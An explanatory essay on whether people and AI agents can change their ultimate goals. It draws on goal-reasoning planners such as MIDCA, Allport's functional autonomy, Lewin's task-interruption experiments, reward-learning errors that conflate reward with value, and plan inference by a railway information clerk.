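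A more promising answer is that she did not *substitute* anything. Substituting a goal sounds like something a person does, and this just happened to her. If we accept that, the claim is only that no agent can reason its way from one top goal to another, because any reason for the change would have to come from a goal it already has. Hume's argument gives this claim some support.

Even the narrower claim has an awkward case. Imagine a collector whose only ultimate goal is that a certain painting should survive. A thief who can read minds threatens to burn it unless she takes a pill that will make her stop caring about it. If she believes the threat, her goal gives her a reason to take the pill. She takes it, the painting survives, and from then on she cares only about roses. Her old goal explains why she gave it up, but her new goal does nothing to protect the painting. One could reply that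 her reasoning only chose the pill and that the pill changed the goal. That reply is consistent with the wording of premise 4, but she knew exactly what the pill would do to her and took it for that reason.

Programs can also lose a goal for reasons that do not depend on a higher goal. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) describes agents whose goals change when their knowledge changes, which fits the argument, but also when they adopt or drop a goal. *The self-organization of goals* describes a reasoning system called NARS, which derives some of its goals and receives other, "original" goals from outside. The system does not need a reason of its own for having an original goal.

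The outside source is often a user who has changed their mind. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) considers what an agent should do when the user's intent changes partway through a task, and how much of its finished work it can still use. Suppose the traveller tells the program on her phone to get her to the wedding, then tells it to find a good walk instead. Her second instruction replaces the highest goal the program had on record, and the program did not reach the new goal by its own reasoning. Her own goal may not have changed, since she may have wanted a pleasant Saturday all along and changed only her plan for it.

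## Programs that change their goals

Most planning programs keep the goal a user gives them until they reach it or fail. Goal reasoning is research on agents that can also form, select and alter goals while they act. *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning* (Cox and Veloso, 1998) argues that in a changing world a planner must often modify its goals as well as its plans. If this is right, some agents may do more than change their plans for a higher goal, depending on what makes the new goal an acceptable replacement for the old one.

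When an agent changes its goal, the new goal often clearly serves a higher one. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. Her immediate goal shifts to fixing the bicycle, but only as an added step in her plan to reach her friend.

In other cases a person helps choose the goal. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes ActorSim, a goal-reasoning system that responds to failure in stages. If a plan fails, the system can try another plan for the same goal. If the goal is out of reach for now, it can defer the goal until conditions change. It drops the goal and forms a new one only in the worst case. A human trainer can then offer an alternative, and the program updates its rules to make similar choices in similar situations. The trainer presumably has a reason for the choice, such as saving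 more people, but the program needs to learn only which goal to pick and when.

### Ways of transforming a goal

Cox and Veloso drew up a taxonomy of goal transformations, which Cox and other colleagues later built into MIDCA, an agent architecture. The transformations work on a goal's logical form, which has a predicate (such as "is in") and arguments (such as "the traveller" and "a taxi").

| Transformation | What it does | Example |
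|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Narrows the predicate | "A is on B" → "A is on B with mortar between" |
| Generalization | Broadens the predicate | The reverse |
| Concretion | Narrows an argument | "In a vehicle" → "in a taxi" |
| Abstraction | Broadens an argument | The reverse |
| Erosion | Lowers a level or amount | "Have £100" → "have £60" |
| Escalation | Raises a level or amount | The reverse |
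| Insertion | Adds a goal | Adds "have an umbrella" |
| Retraction | Removes a goal | Removes "have an umbrella" |
| Substitution | Puts an equivalent goal in its place | "Not (late or wet)" → "not late and not wet" |
| Identity | Changes nothing | "In a taxi" → "in a taxi" |

"Substitution" here only rewords the goal, so it is not the kind that the disputed claim rules out. In Carbonell's example, Billy gives up a bicycle ride for a candy bar. The nearest equivalent in this scheme is to retract one goal and insert another.

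When a goal is narrowed by specialization or concretion, achieving the new goal also achieves the old one, as with Ruth's running target. Generalization, abstraction and erosion don't guarantee this. Suppose the traveller wants £100 for a wedding present and can raise only £60. She can buy fewer bottles if she planned to give wine, but the £60 may be no use if she had promised to pay for a £100 coat. The erosion is the same in both cases, and the goal "have £100" doesn't include what the money is for.

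Cox and his colleagues want an agent to alter its goal no more than the situation requires. In one of their examples, an agent plans to secure a town centre, but the battle moves to an adjacent location, so the agent should secure that location instead. They warn that an agent that retracts goals too freely could empty its goal list and "succeed" by doing nothing.

### A tower without enough mortar

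One test of goal change used a simulated world of blocks. MIDCA's task was to build towers with mortar between the blocks, but the mortar could run out. Each block in a tower earned one point, and each mortared joint earned another.

MIDCA has one cycle that perceives, plans and acts, and a second that monitors the first. Suppose the goal is a tower of four blocks, with B on C, C on A and A on D. It needs three pieces of mortar, and there is only one. The change then goes as follows:

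1. The first cycle looks for a plan and finds none.
2. The second cycle treats the missing plan as an anomaly and adopts a goal of its own, that the first cycle should have an achievable goal.
3. It generalizes two of the three joints from "on with mortar" to "on".
4. The first cycle plans for the new goal and builds the tower with one mortared joint.

This tower earns five of seven possible points under the scoring rule. An agent that kept the original goal would earn none, because it would have no plan to carry out.

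The experiment compared an agent that changed its goals with one that kept them fixed, in 260 runs that varied the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The two did equally well when there was enough mortar, but when it was scarce, the agent that changed its goals got a larger share of the maximum score, and the score with fixed goals fell to zero in some conditions.

The second cycle's goal is in a sense a higher goal, but it doesn't explain why a weaker tower is an acceptable replacement, since a single block on the table would also be achievable. MIDCA chose the weaker tower because its designers had placed "on" directly above "on with mortar" in a hierarchy of predicates. This choice earned points because the designers had also assigned some value to unmortared blocks. If they had deducted points for towers that might fall on someone, the agent with fixed goals could have outscored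 MIDCA by building nothing.

MIDCA's designers could also have put the change inside the planner. A method for building towers can use mortar if there is some and stack the blocks without it otherwise. The resulting tower would be the same, but the program would seem to have one goal, a tower, and two plans for it. Whether MIDCA changed its goal or its plan therefore depends partly on where its designers encoded the alternative.

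### When similarity or a ranking decides

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes a more explicit standard that Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso proposed in 2023. Their method chooses a new goal during execution by solving an optimization problem based on each candidate's distance from the original goal, its consistency with the actions already taken, and the cost of a plan to reach it. In a related example, a delivery truck that uses more fuel than expected could deliver only one of its two packages or unload both at another location.

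Suppose the distance is the number of original delivery conditions that the new goal leaves unmet. Delivering one package leaves one unmet, and unloading both at D leaves two, so delivering one package is closer to the original goal. That choice is sensible if the packages are presents for two different children, but if they contain a tent and its poles, the customer would probably rather collect both from D. The right replacement depends on what the packages are for, which this distance does not measure.

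The measure only selects the truck's next goal. It isn't a higher goal, because the truck doesn't drive anywhere in order to produce similarity. The truck replaces one goal with another without representing any goal that both serve. The designers may have chosen the measure because similar goals usually serve a customer's purpose equally well, in which case the higher goal is the customer's.

*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* describes an agent that can replace its goals with dissimilar ones. When circumstances change which top-level goals the agent prefers, it discards its old trees of subgoals and starts a new tree for each new goal. If no new set of goals is clearly preferable, it keeps the old ones. Starting over can waste work, because the agent loses its existing plans even for a goal that appears in both sets. The agent accepts the new goals based on a ranking, which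 need not be a higher goal.

### Responding to surprises and problems

In Aha and colleagues' collection, Bobrow and his co-authors describe a simulated driver that changes its goals when it is surprised. The driver compares the predicted effect of each action with what it observes. On ice, the car doesn't turn as predicted. Without the mechanism for handling surprises, the driver turns the wheel further and crashes into a building on the corner.

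With the mechanism switched on, the driver detects that the actions it would use to get back on course no longer work. It suspends its route goal and gives priority to two safety goals that had been in the background, regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction of movement, brakes, misses the turn and stops beyond the ice. Then it returns the safety goals to the background and plans a new route. It also adds ice to its model of road hazards, so it drives around the next patch.

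Bobrow's paper calls this "goal substitution", but the driver changed only which goals it was actively pursuing. It had the safety goals all along and never gave up its destination. The new route is an acceptable replacement for the old one because both lead to the destination, but the program gives the safety goals priority because it follows a rule about failed predictions, not because a crash would keep the driver from arriving.

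*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must maintain continuously, from transient goals, such as reaching a destination. It also separates an agent's goals from its mission, which can stay the same while the agent adds or modifies goals. In this scheme, the mission is a higher goal, and an agent that changes the goals under it is changing its plan.

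Cox describes agents that form a goal by explaining a surprise. For example, a mother expects her baby to be calm, but it cries. She concludes that it is hungry, adopts the goal of ending its hunger, and fetches a bottle. Her goal is acceptable because achieving it removes the cause of the problem.

In a version of the blocks world that included house-building and fires, one program learned from examples which goal to adopt in each kind of state, such as putting out the fire when a block was burning. A second program traced the cause of the fires and adopted the goal of catching the arsonist. Over 1,000 time steps, the first program performed 54.2 per cent better than a program that generated no goals, and the second performed 245.4 per cent better.

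An explanation can suggest several goals. Suppose cargo planes are waiting to be unloaded because the workers are on strike over low pay and bad conditions. The managers could raise wages, improve conditions, mislead the workers about the conditions, or hire strikebreakers. If all four would protect profits, that higher goal is a reason to consider each of them but not a way to decide between them. Cox suggests it is better to ask why the workers chose to stop. They had unloaded planes for the same pay before, so the conditions are the more likely reason.

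Cox also complains that planners often have no reason for their goals. The goal of putting block A on block B comes with no reason, whereas the goal of putting a roof on a house to keep water out includes one. As with the taxi, a program has grounds for accepting a replacement for the roof, such as a tarpaulin, only if it represents what the roof is for. A later work, *The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020), rejects the usual description of a problem as an initial state and a goal state, and defines a problem as a state of the world that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions.

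### Is goal reasoning only planning?

In their 2017 workshop paper *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml argued that a program can change its goals without a separate goal reasoner. They were responding to experiments by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, which included three scenarios in a strategy game where a planner with a goal reasoner did better than one that planned once or one that kept replanning for its original goal.

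Paredes and Ruml built a simpler game, Harvester World, with the same kinds of difficulty. A harvester collects food on a grid where food, enemies or obstacles may be out of sight. Delivering food to the base earns 50 points, each move costs 1, and sharing a cell with an enemy costs 10. At each step the planner imagines *N* complete worlds that fit what it has seen. For an action *a* that leads from state *s* to *s*′, it estimates

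Q(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + (1/*N*) Σ plancost(*s*′, *w*ᵢ)

Here C is the cost of the action, and plancost is the cost of the best plan from *s*′ in the imagined world *w*ᵢ, with rewards counting as negative costs. The planner takes the action with the lowest estimate, observes the result and starts again.

It handled all three scenarios:

- **Resource gathering.** The harvester sets out for food at position 7, finds some at position 4 and takes that back instead. If the base is at position 0, the trip back takes four moves, while going on to position 7 first would take ten and deliver the same single load.
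- **Escort.** An enemy is somewhere out of sight. The planner sends a defender along with the harvester before it has seen the enemy, because it has imagined worlds in which the two meet.
- **Exploration.** Hidden obstacles block the way to one of two pieces of food. The harvester tries to reach it, runs into the obstacles, and goes for the other.

In the first and third scenarios, either piece of food serves the goal of having food at the base, even though the harvester seems to swap one goal for another. The escort scenario is more complicated because the planner has to weigh food against damage. It uses the points to do this, but, like the traveller's utilities, they don't show that getting food and avoiding damage both serve a higher goal.

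The evidence against a separate goal reasoner is limited. Paredes and Ruml didn't compare their planner with one, and they tested the first and third scenarios on only one map each. They accept that such problems may require goal reasoning but deny that it needs its own component. For larger tasks, they suggest several planners at different levels. A higher planner might choose the action "rescue survivors", which the planner below would treat as a goal. Switching to "treat wounded" would change the higher planner's plan and give the lower planner a new goal.

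Goal-reasoning researchers can reply that something still has to supply the top-level goals or scoring rule. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues distinguish closed problems, where the goal is fixed and the agent must work out how to achieve it, from open problems, where the agent must also work out which goals to pursue. The planner in Harvester World could switch to newly discovered food because Paredes and Ruml had already decided that any food was worth 50 points. A designer could try to assign a value to everything an agent might encounter, but would then be doing the agent's goal reasoning.

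Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also ask how little of classical planning has to change for an agent to change its goals. Much earlier work used worlds full of hidden facts and chance events. Their example is an adventure game in which the player can see everything relevant and every action has a predictable result. They keep most of the classical assumptions, but let the agent plan while acting and drop a ninth, usually unstated, assumption that its goals stay the same. A rule *r* for changing goals then looks much like a STRIPS operator:

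β(*g*, *r*, *s*) = (*g* \ DEL(*r*)) ∪ ADD(*r*)

If the rule's preconditions hold, it removes the conditions in DEL from the current goal *g* and adds those in ADD. Otherwise *g* stays the same. For example, when the player meets a character who wants a key, such a rule can add the goal "the character has the key". Goal change therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty or surprise.

The formula places no limit on what the new goal may be. A rule could replace "be on the train" with an unrelated goal such as "own a parrot". Cardona-Rivera and colleagues propose that agents should reconsider their goals when an invariant, a condition they must maintain, no longer holds. Such a condition is itself a goal, and a new goal that restores it is a means to it. Their definition doesn't require the new goal to restore anything, so the formalism permits true substitution, but it gives no reason for an agent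 to make one. It also isn't obvious which invariant fails when a character asks for a key.

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) gives a formula for agents built on language models in which each new goal is the result of a reasoning step that takes in the agent's history, current goal and tools. Its example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and proposes new goals based on what it discovers. The formula includes no similarity measure, score or higher goal, so any standard for a good replacement goal has to come from the agent's own reasoning or its instructions.

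Such agents can also lose a goal without choosing to. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents still have difficulty keeping to a goal over long interactions because of distractions, accumulated errors and inherited drift. An agent that sets out to book a train and ends up comparing hotels may, like the hill walker who fell ill, have a new goal that it did not reason its way to.

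### Goals that have to fit together

A dieter who wants cheesecake as much as he wants to keep to his diet may settle for a low-calorie dessert. He had no direct desire for it, but he accepts it because it partly satisfies both of the desires he did have. Wassel and Thomason admit in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals* that their logic cannot readily produce this compromise, because it makes one of the conflicting desires override the other.

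Adjusting goals is central to Thagard and Millgram's theory of deliberative coherence, in which people choose whole sets of actions and goals that fit together. The theory doesn't sharply distinguish actions from goals, since getting to the airport is both an action and a subgoal of flying somewhere.

The program DECO represents each action and goal as a node in a network. A positive link joins two nodes if one helps to achieve the other, and a negative link joins them if they conflict. Both kinds of link work in both directions. Goals that matter in themselves also have a link to a node that is always active. The program adjusts all the nodes together until their activations settle at values between −1 and 1. It then accepts the actions and goals with activations above zero and rejects those with activations below zero.

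In the main example, Howard, an expert on decisions, must decide whether to take a job at another university. He values scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness for their own sake. Moving would bring prestige, salary, excitement and a better intellectual environment, while staying would be more comfortable for him and his family. DECO selects moving. The process that selects this action also changes how much his goals count. It gives his own comfort a much lower activation than his other goals, because comfort conflicts with excitement. If he also values his own and his family's comfort for their own sake, DECO selects staying.

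The theory also allows a goal to follow from an action. Someone who enjoys running every day may decide to run a marathon because it suits his daily running, which then becomes a means to the marathon. Similarly, an academic whose teaching and research compete for time may decide to write a book based on her course, because the book would help with both.

Thagard and Millgram deny that coherence is the higher goal here, holding that such a system moves towards greater coherence and not towards an ultimate goal. They do suggest that well-being depends as much on coherence as on achieving goals, so a defender of a single top goal could say that people revise their goals in order to be well. But if the academic wanted only to end the conflict, giving up research might do as well as writing the book. She may not want to give up research, and is looking for a way to keep both goals.

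DECO doesn't show that people revise their goals like this. Somebody has to enter each new goal, and most of the links in Howard's case have the same strength because his real priorities are unknown. But DECO can represent loops that a strict chain of goals rules out. Suppose a woman wants a job so she can buy food, and wants food so she can survive. She then enjoys the job so much that she wants to survive in order to keep doing it. In a chain, survival would be a subgoal of itself, but in DECO survival and the job can support each other. If she inherited enough money to live on and kept working, the job would no longer be only a plan for buying food.

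## Do means become ends? Evidence from people and learning systems

The woman who keeps her job after inheriting enough to live on seems to want the job for its own sake, though she first wanted it as a means. Her case is a serious problem for the claim that agents change only their plans, not their terminal goals. But staying in the job doesn't establish that she has a new terminal goal. She may be following an old plan out of habit, or the job may now serve another purpose that nobody has noticed, such as getting her out of the house.

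### Motives that outlive their purpose

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this functional autonomy and gave many everyday examples:

| Person | First reason | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor | To earn a living | Is a wealthy banker but still craves the sea |
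| Musician | To answer a slur on his playing | Nobody taunts him now, but he loves his instrument above everything |
| Student | The course was compulsory, or met at a convenient hour | Stays absorbed in the subject, perhaps for life |
| Workman | Job security and praise | Cannot do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money |
| Mother | Fear of the neighbours or the law, or hope of support in old age | Stands by a son who disgraces her and drains her resources |

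Allport argued against theories that trace every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, held that a collector of ornaments, a kindly philanthropist and a mother all draw their energy from the parental instinct. Such theories resemble Hobbs and Gordon's model, in which every goal serves thriving, except that they allow several top goals. Allport replied that the past explains only where a motive came from, and that "whatever drives, drives now". The sailor's need for wages explains how his craving for the sea began, but the craving can't serve that need now that he is rich.

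A defender of higher goals can accept this and propose that sailing now serves a different purpose, perhaps giving the banker some peace. Sailing would then have changed from a plan for earning a living into a plan for peace, and both could serve a good life. This suggestion is reasonable and testable. If someone lends him a quiet cottage in the mountains and he stops missing the sea, it was probably right. If he still misses the sea, the defender can propose another purpose, but that one needs a test too.

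The mother is a harder case for the defender, because Allport describes her as getting so little from her devotion. She doesn't seem to stand by her son to avoid feeling guilty. Many mothers would surely refuse a pill that let them abandon their sons without guilt, because their sons would still be alone. Her goal concerns her son and not her own feelings, and it seems to be a new terminal goal, since she once looked after him only for reasons that no longer apply.

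Not everything on Allport's list is a goal, however, because a pattern of behaviour can outlast its cause without becoming an end. He reports that rats which learned a habit when they were hungry often performed it when they were full, and that rats trained on a long path to food kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them very often. The long path was a poor plan for getting the same food, and the rats kept to it only for a time, so it was more likely a lingering habit than something they had come to want. Allport also includes phobias, but someone with a lasting fear of trains does not aim to be afraid.

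McDougall objected that if means became ends through use, people would feel most driven to do the things they have practised most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport conceded the point and amended his theory, proposing that a skill motivates people only until they have fully mastered it. A child learning to dress and a new driver both practise for the sake of the activity, but dressing and driving become mere means again once they are automatic. On Allport's account, art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever perfects them.

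This amendment answers McDougall's objection, but it also helps the defender of higher goals. If the new driver loses interest once she has mastered the car, mastery looks like the goal and practice looks like the plan for reaching it. The amendment also fits the musician much better than the mother, who isn't trying to perfect a skill.

Small children offer a cleaner example of a means becoming part of an end. According to Kurt Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science*, a six-month-old reaching for a rattle is just as satisfied if someone hands it over, but a three-year-old trying to jump down from the third step may refuse help. Help would spoil the older child's goal, because doing it alone has become part of what the child wants. Lewin also reports experiments by H. F. Wright in which children preferred a toy that was slightly harder to reach, but chose the easier of two tools for reaching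 the same object. A preference for the more difficult option is therefore some evidence that the agent does not see it as a mere means.

### Interrupted tasks and their substitutes

People can become attached even to tasks that a stranger has just given them. Allport cited experiments by Lewin's students in Berlin as evidence of this, and argued that completing a task can become a motive in its own right. Lewin himself explained the attachment by proposing that forming an intention creates a "quasi-need", a tension that lasts until the person reaches the goal. He thought a quasi-need usually still depends on the needs behind the intention.

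*Task interruption* (van Bergen, 1968), a critical review of this research, describes the main experiment by Maria Ovsiankina, one of those students. Twenty-eight people, mostly university students, each received 8 to 12 small tasks. Ovsiankina interrupted some tasks by handing over the materials for the next one, and others by a staged accident, such as dropping a box of paper clips and asking for help. Afterwards she busied herself with her notes and left the person alone. People went back to all 47 of the tasks she had interrupted "by accident", and to 79 per cent of the 94 she had interrupted openly.

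Ovsiankina's figures may be too high because, as van Bergen points out, anyone who had resumed one task without her complaining knew that resuming was allowed. But people do tend to resume interrupted tasks. In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier (2025) combined 21 studies and found an average resumption rate of 67 per cent. They found no support for the better-known claim that people generally remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones.

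Resuming a task doesn't show that finishing it is an end. The person may want to please the experimenter or prove their ability. In 1933, two more of Lewin's students, Käte Lissner and Wera Mahler, published relevant experiments. Lissner interrupted a task, gave the person another one to complete, and watched whether they returned to the first. The more a substitute task reduced resumption, the higher its "substitute value".

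Lissner found that substitute tasks worked better when they were more like the original task and when they were more difficult. We would expect this if people wanted to show what they could do, because success at a harder task of the same kind shows their ability at least as well. If so, the original task was a plan for a goal that the substitute also served.

Boredom could also partly explain why people are less likely to resume an interrupted task after completing a similar one. Lewin reports that repeating an activity makes people tired of similar ones, so a substitute might put them off the original task without satisfying any goal. One could test this by interrupting the substitute too. If people were still less likely to resume the original, that would suggest boredom, because the interrupted substitute would not have satisfied a wish to succeed.

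Mahler studied 155 children and adults, about 78 per cent of whom resumed an interrupted task. She let people finish the task by acting, by talking or just by thinking. On her scale, where a higher number means a better substitute, finishing by action averaged 2.3 and finishing by talking 1.2. Saying how to finish was a good substitute when the task was arithmetic, because people wanted an answer and could give it in words, but it was almost worthless when the task was making a box, because they wanted the box itself.

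Thinking the task through had no measurable substitute value, even for problems, which is surprising because a person who silently works out the answer has already solved the problem. Lewin infers that satisfaction often requires letting another person know. If so, solving the problem was partly a means to the unstated higher goal of showing the experimenter the solution.

Whether a person accepts a substitute can also show what their goal is. In a study by Adler, children aged seven to ten had to stop building a toy house and then build an identical one. For the younger children, building a house for Mary was no substitute for building one for Johnny, although they could see that the two activities were alike. For the older children it was a considerable substitute, but only when the experiment emphasised house-building itself. Building a house for Mary achieves the goal "I have built a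 house" but not the goal "Johnny has a house".

These results mostly support the view that an interrupted task remains a plan for something else. An experiment by Birenbaum also supports it: people "forgot" to carry out an intention if the needs behind it had been satisfied in the meantime. But people can also choose substitutes that don't serve their original goal. Students who failed to throw rings over a bottle threw them over nearby hooks instead, which often gave them no lasting satisfaction and seemed only to upset them more. An observer who assumed that the bottle and the hooks served the same higher goal would have expected the hooks to help.

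### When an activity fuses with its goal

Psychologists use the term means-goal fusion for an association between an activity and its goal so close that doing the activity feels like achieving the goal. A person who starts running for her health may come to feel healthy by running. Fusion could explain how a means comes to feel like an end while the person still holds the original goal. If fusion is the cause, separating the activity from the goal should make the activity less attractive.

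Ghibellini and Meier describe two experiments on interrupted puzzles that bear on this idea, although neither measured fusion directly. In one, McGraw and Fiala interrupted 40 students who were working on a jigsaw. Students who had been told beforehand that they would be paid for taking part were noticeably less likely to go back to the puzzle. McGraw and Fiala concluded that the goal of taking part had replaced the goal of finishing. On their account, the money turned something people would have done for its own sake into a means. But the unpaid students may also have had a higher goal, such as feeling competent, and the payment may have made that goal matter less.

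Reeve and colleagues tried to separate the urge to finish from interest in the activity. They had 181 students solve puzzles. Some students competed and won, some competed and lost because the researchers had arranged it, and some did not compete. A time limit interrupted their work. The researchers then recorded whether the students resumed a puzzle, which measured the urge to finish, and how long they spent on it, which measured interest. About 63 per cent of all the students resumed a puzzle. Winning increased both measures, but it had a larger effect on interest. Students also showed interest in puzzles they had already completed.

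Interest that lasts after the puzzle is completed can't be a plan for completing it. It may still be a plan for feeling competent, which would explain why winning increased it. Or winning may have made the students like puzzles for their own sake, as Allport's student came to like his subject. To test which explanation is right, the researchers could have offered the winners another way to feel just as competent and seen whether they still chose the puzzles.

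### How a program learns to value a means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores what happens now, while a value function estimates how much reward will follow. If we treat reward as the program's goal, the value function is part of how it pursues that goal.

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a station and along a street to a customer, and receives a reward of 10 on delivery. It starts with a value of 0 for both places. Each time it leaves a place *s* for the next place *s*′, it updates its estimate by a common rule:

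V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + ½[*r* + V(*s*′) − V(*s*)]

Here *r* is the reward it receives on the way. The estimate for each place moves halfway towards the sum of that reward and the estimate for the next place. A delivery ends the trip, so there is no next estimate to add.

| | Value of station | Value of street |
|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After trip 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| After trip 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
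| After many trips | 10 | 10 |
| Reward stops, one trip later | 10 | 5 |
| Two trips later | 7.5 | 2.5 |

After many trips, the station has a value of 10, although the robot has never received a reward there. This value is a forecast of later reward, much like the traveller's belief that reaching the station will get her to the wedding, so the robot has not acquired a new goal.

When the reward stops, the forecast is out of date. The value of the street drops after one trip, but the station keeps its full value because the robot compares it with the old estimate for the street. For a while, the robot's estimates still give it a reason to visit a station that no longer leads to a reward. A few more trips would show that the station was a persisting plan, though someone who saw only the early trips might conclude that it had become an end.

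### A means that a program mistakes for an end

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a person's estimates of value get into a program's *reward* function, as when Alice's assistant assumes that she enjoys the vegetables she eats for her health. This mistake can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though it encourages steps towards what the person wants. In their example, the agent stays at an intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

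That agent goes round three states: a common state that pays 0, an instrumental goal that pays −1 and a terminal goal that pays *M*. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε each turn. With *M* = 20 and an average wait of 100 turns, as before, ε is 1/100, and an agent that always moves on earns the best possible average per turn:

*r*\* = ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.19/1.02 ≈ 0.186

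Reaching the instrumental goal puts the agent 100 turns ahead of where it would be in the common state. A turn is worth 0.186 on average, so the instrumental goal's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's. The terminal goal's value is about 19.8 higher than the common state's, so the instrumental goal has nearly the highest value even though it has the lowest reward.

A learned reward function "conflates" reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

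(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The next table sets the value of the common state at 0 and shows the effect of small amounts of conflation.

| β | Learned reward at instrumental goal | Learned average if the agent always moves on | What the agent does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | Moves on | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Moves on | 0.19 |
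| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stays | −1 |

The agent switches from the best policy to the worst when β passes about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this result once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. When β is at least 0.1, their proof covers every case where the wait averages more than 30 turns and *M* is above 900, though the table shows that an *M* of 20 can be enough.

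The long wait matters as much as the large reward. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a twentieth of *M*. The agent then gets stuck only if the wait averages more than 19 turns, however large *M* is. With a shorter wait, the agent can return to the terminal goal often enough to make moving on worthwhile.

A program can learn this error from people's choices. In a common method of reward learning, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the program infers rewards on the assumption that she tends to prefer the clip with more reward. If one clip ends in the common state and the other at the instrumental goal, she may prefer the second because of what comes next, but the program assigns the reward to the instrumental goal itself.

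Marklund and colleagues prove that the program can learn the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. This happens if she judges each clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, the clips are single steps, and the program has unlimited data connecting all the states. With a wait of 100 turns, the agent then gets stuck for any *M* above about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

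One remedy is to give the program a better model of how people choose. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a program can infer people's goals, whatever their beliefs, if it accounts for the value they see in a clip's last state. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult, and that small errors can be enough to cause the problem.

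Another remedy is to use an action's "advantage" as the reward, which is its value minus the value of acting as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues discuss work on advantage by Knox and others. At the instrumental goal, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of about −1.19, so an agent rewarded this way would move on. But Knox and others found that agents did poorly in a set of test tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

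The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can often visit high-value states whose reward is well below average. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has a similar structure. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. When Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a learned reward function, the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

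A program that treats patients for compulsive handwashing could fail in the same way. A therapist might ask a patient to wait a minute before washing, then gradually lengthen the wait. If the program's reward function credits each short wait, and a cured patient stops coming, the program can earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient.

In these cases, no agent first has a goal as a means and later has it as an end. The person who compared the clips still wants the terminal goal, but the program that learned from her choices inferred her goal incorrectly. The agent trained on the result treats the instrumental goal as an end from the start. Evolution may have given people some of their ends in a similar way. Biologists often explain inborn desires for food and play by their indirect contribution to genetic fitness, but a child who wants to play never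 wanted to spread her genes, so play was never her plan for spreading them. Allport's mother is different because she first cared for her son for her own sake and later for his.

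## Finding the goal behind a request or an action

Allport knew that his sailor had first gone to sea to earn a living, so he could see that the man's reason had changed. An observer usually knows much less. A clerk may hear one question from a stranger, or a passer-by may see someone stop and turn round. The observer then has to work out what the person wants and whether she wants it for the sake of something else.

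### The clerk at the information booth

In the late 1970s, James Allen, Raymond Perrault and Philip Cohen treated this problem as planning in reverse. They held that a speaker says something as a step in a plan, and a hearer understands it by working out the rest of the plan. Allen wrote a program that did this in the role of a clerk at a railway station information booth.

Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, give the example of a passenger who asks when the next train to Montreal leaves. The clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." He mentions the gate because he assumes that she wants to board the train, and she has to find the gate to do that. They call knowing the gate an obstacle, meaning a goal in the speaker's plan that she can't easily achieve without help.

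Sometimes the goal behind a question makes the literal answer useless. If a driver asks where the nearest service station is, and that station is closed, "Two blocks east" is true but misleading, because he presumably wants to buy something there.

The clerk can infer a lot from a few words because he expects passengers to have one of only two goals, boarding a train or meeting one. Suppose a passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and the passenger must want to board it. She already knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk answers "Gate 8".

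### One inference, rule by rule

A planner that wants a result looks for an action that would bring it about. A hearer who observes the action can run the same rule backwards and guess that the agent wants the result. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, set out a group of these backward rules, including the following:

- **Action to effect:** if she wants an action done, she may want its effect.
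- **Precondition to action:** if she wants a condition to hold, she may want an action that requires it.
- **Knowing to wanting:** if she wants to know whether something is true, she may want it to be true.

Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, apply these rules to the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The clerk reasons as follows:

1. Taken literally, the question means that she wants to know whether I know the departure time.
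2. She may therefore want me to know it (knowing to wanting).
3. I have to know the time before I can tell her, so she may want me to tell her (precondition to action).
4. If I tell her, she will know the time, so she may want to know it (action to effect).

Let *S* be the clerk, *A* the passenger and *t* the departure time. B(*S*, …) means that *S* believes something, W(*A*, …) that *A* wants something, and ⇒ that the next line is a plausible guess:

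B(*S*, W(*A*, *A* knows whether *S* knows *t*))
⇒ B(*S*, W(*A*, *S* knows *t*))
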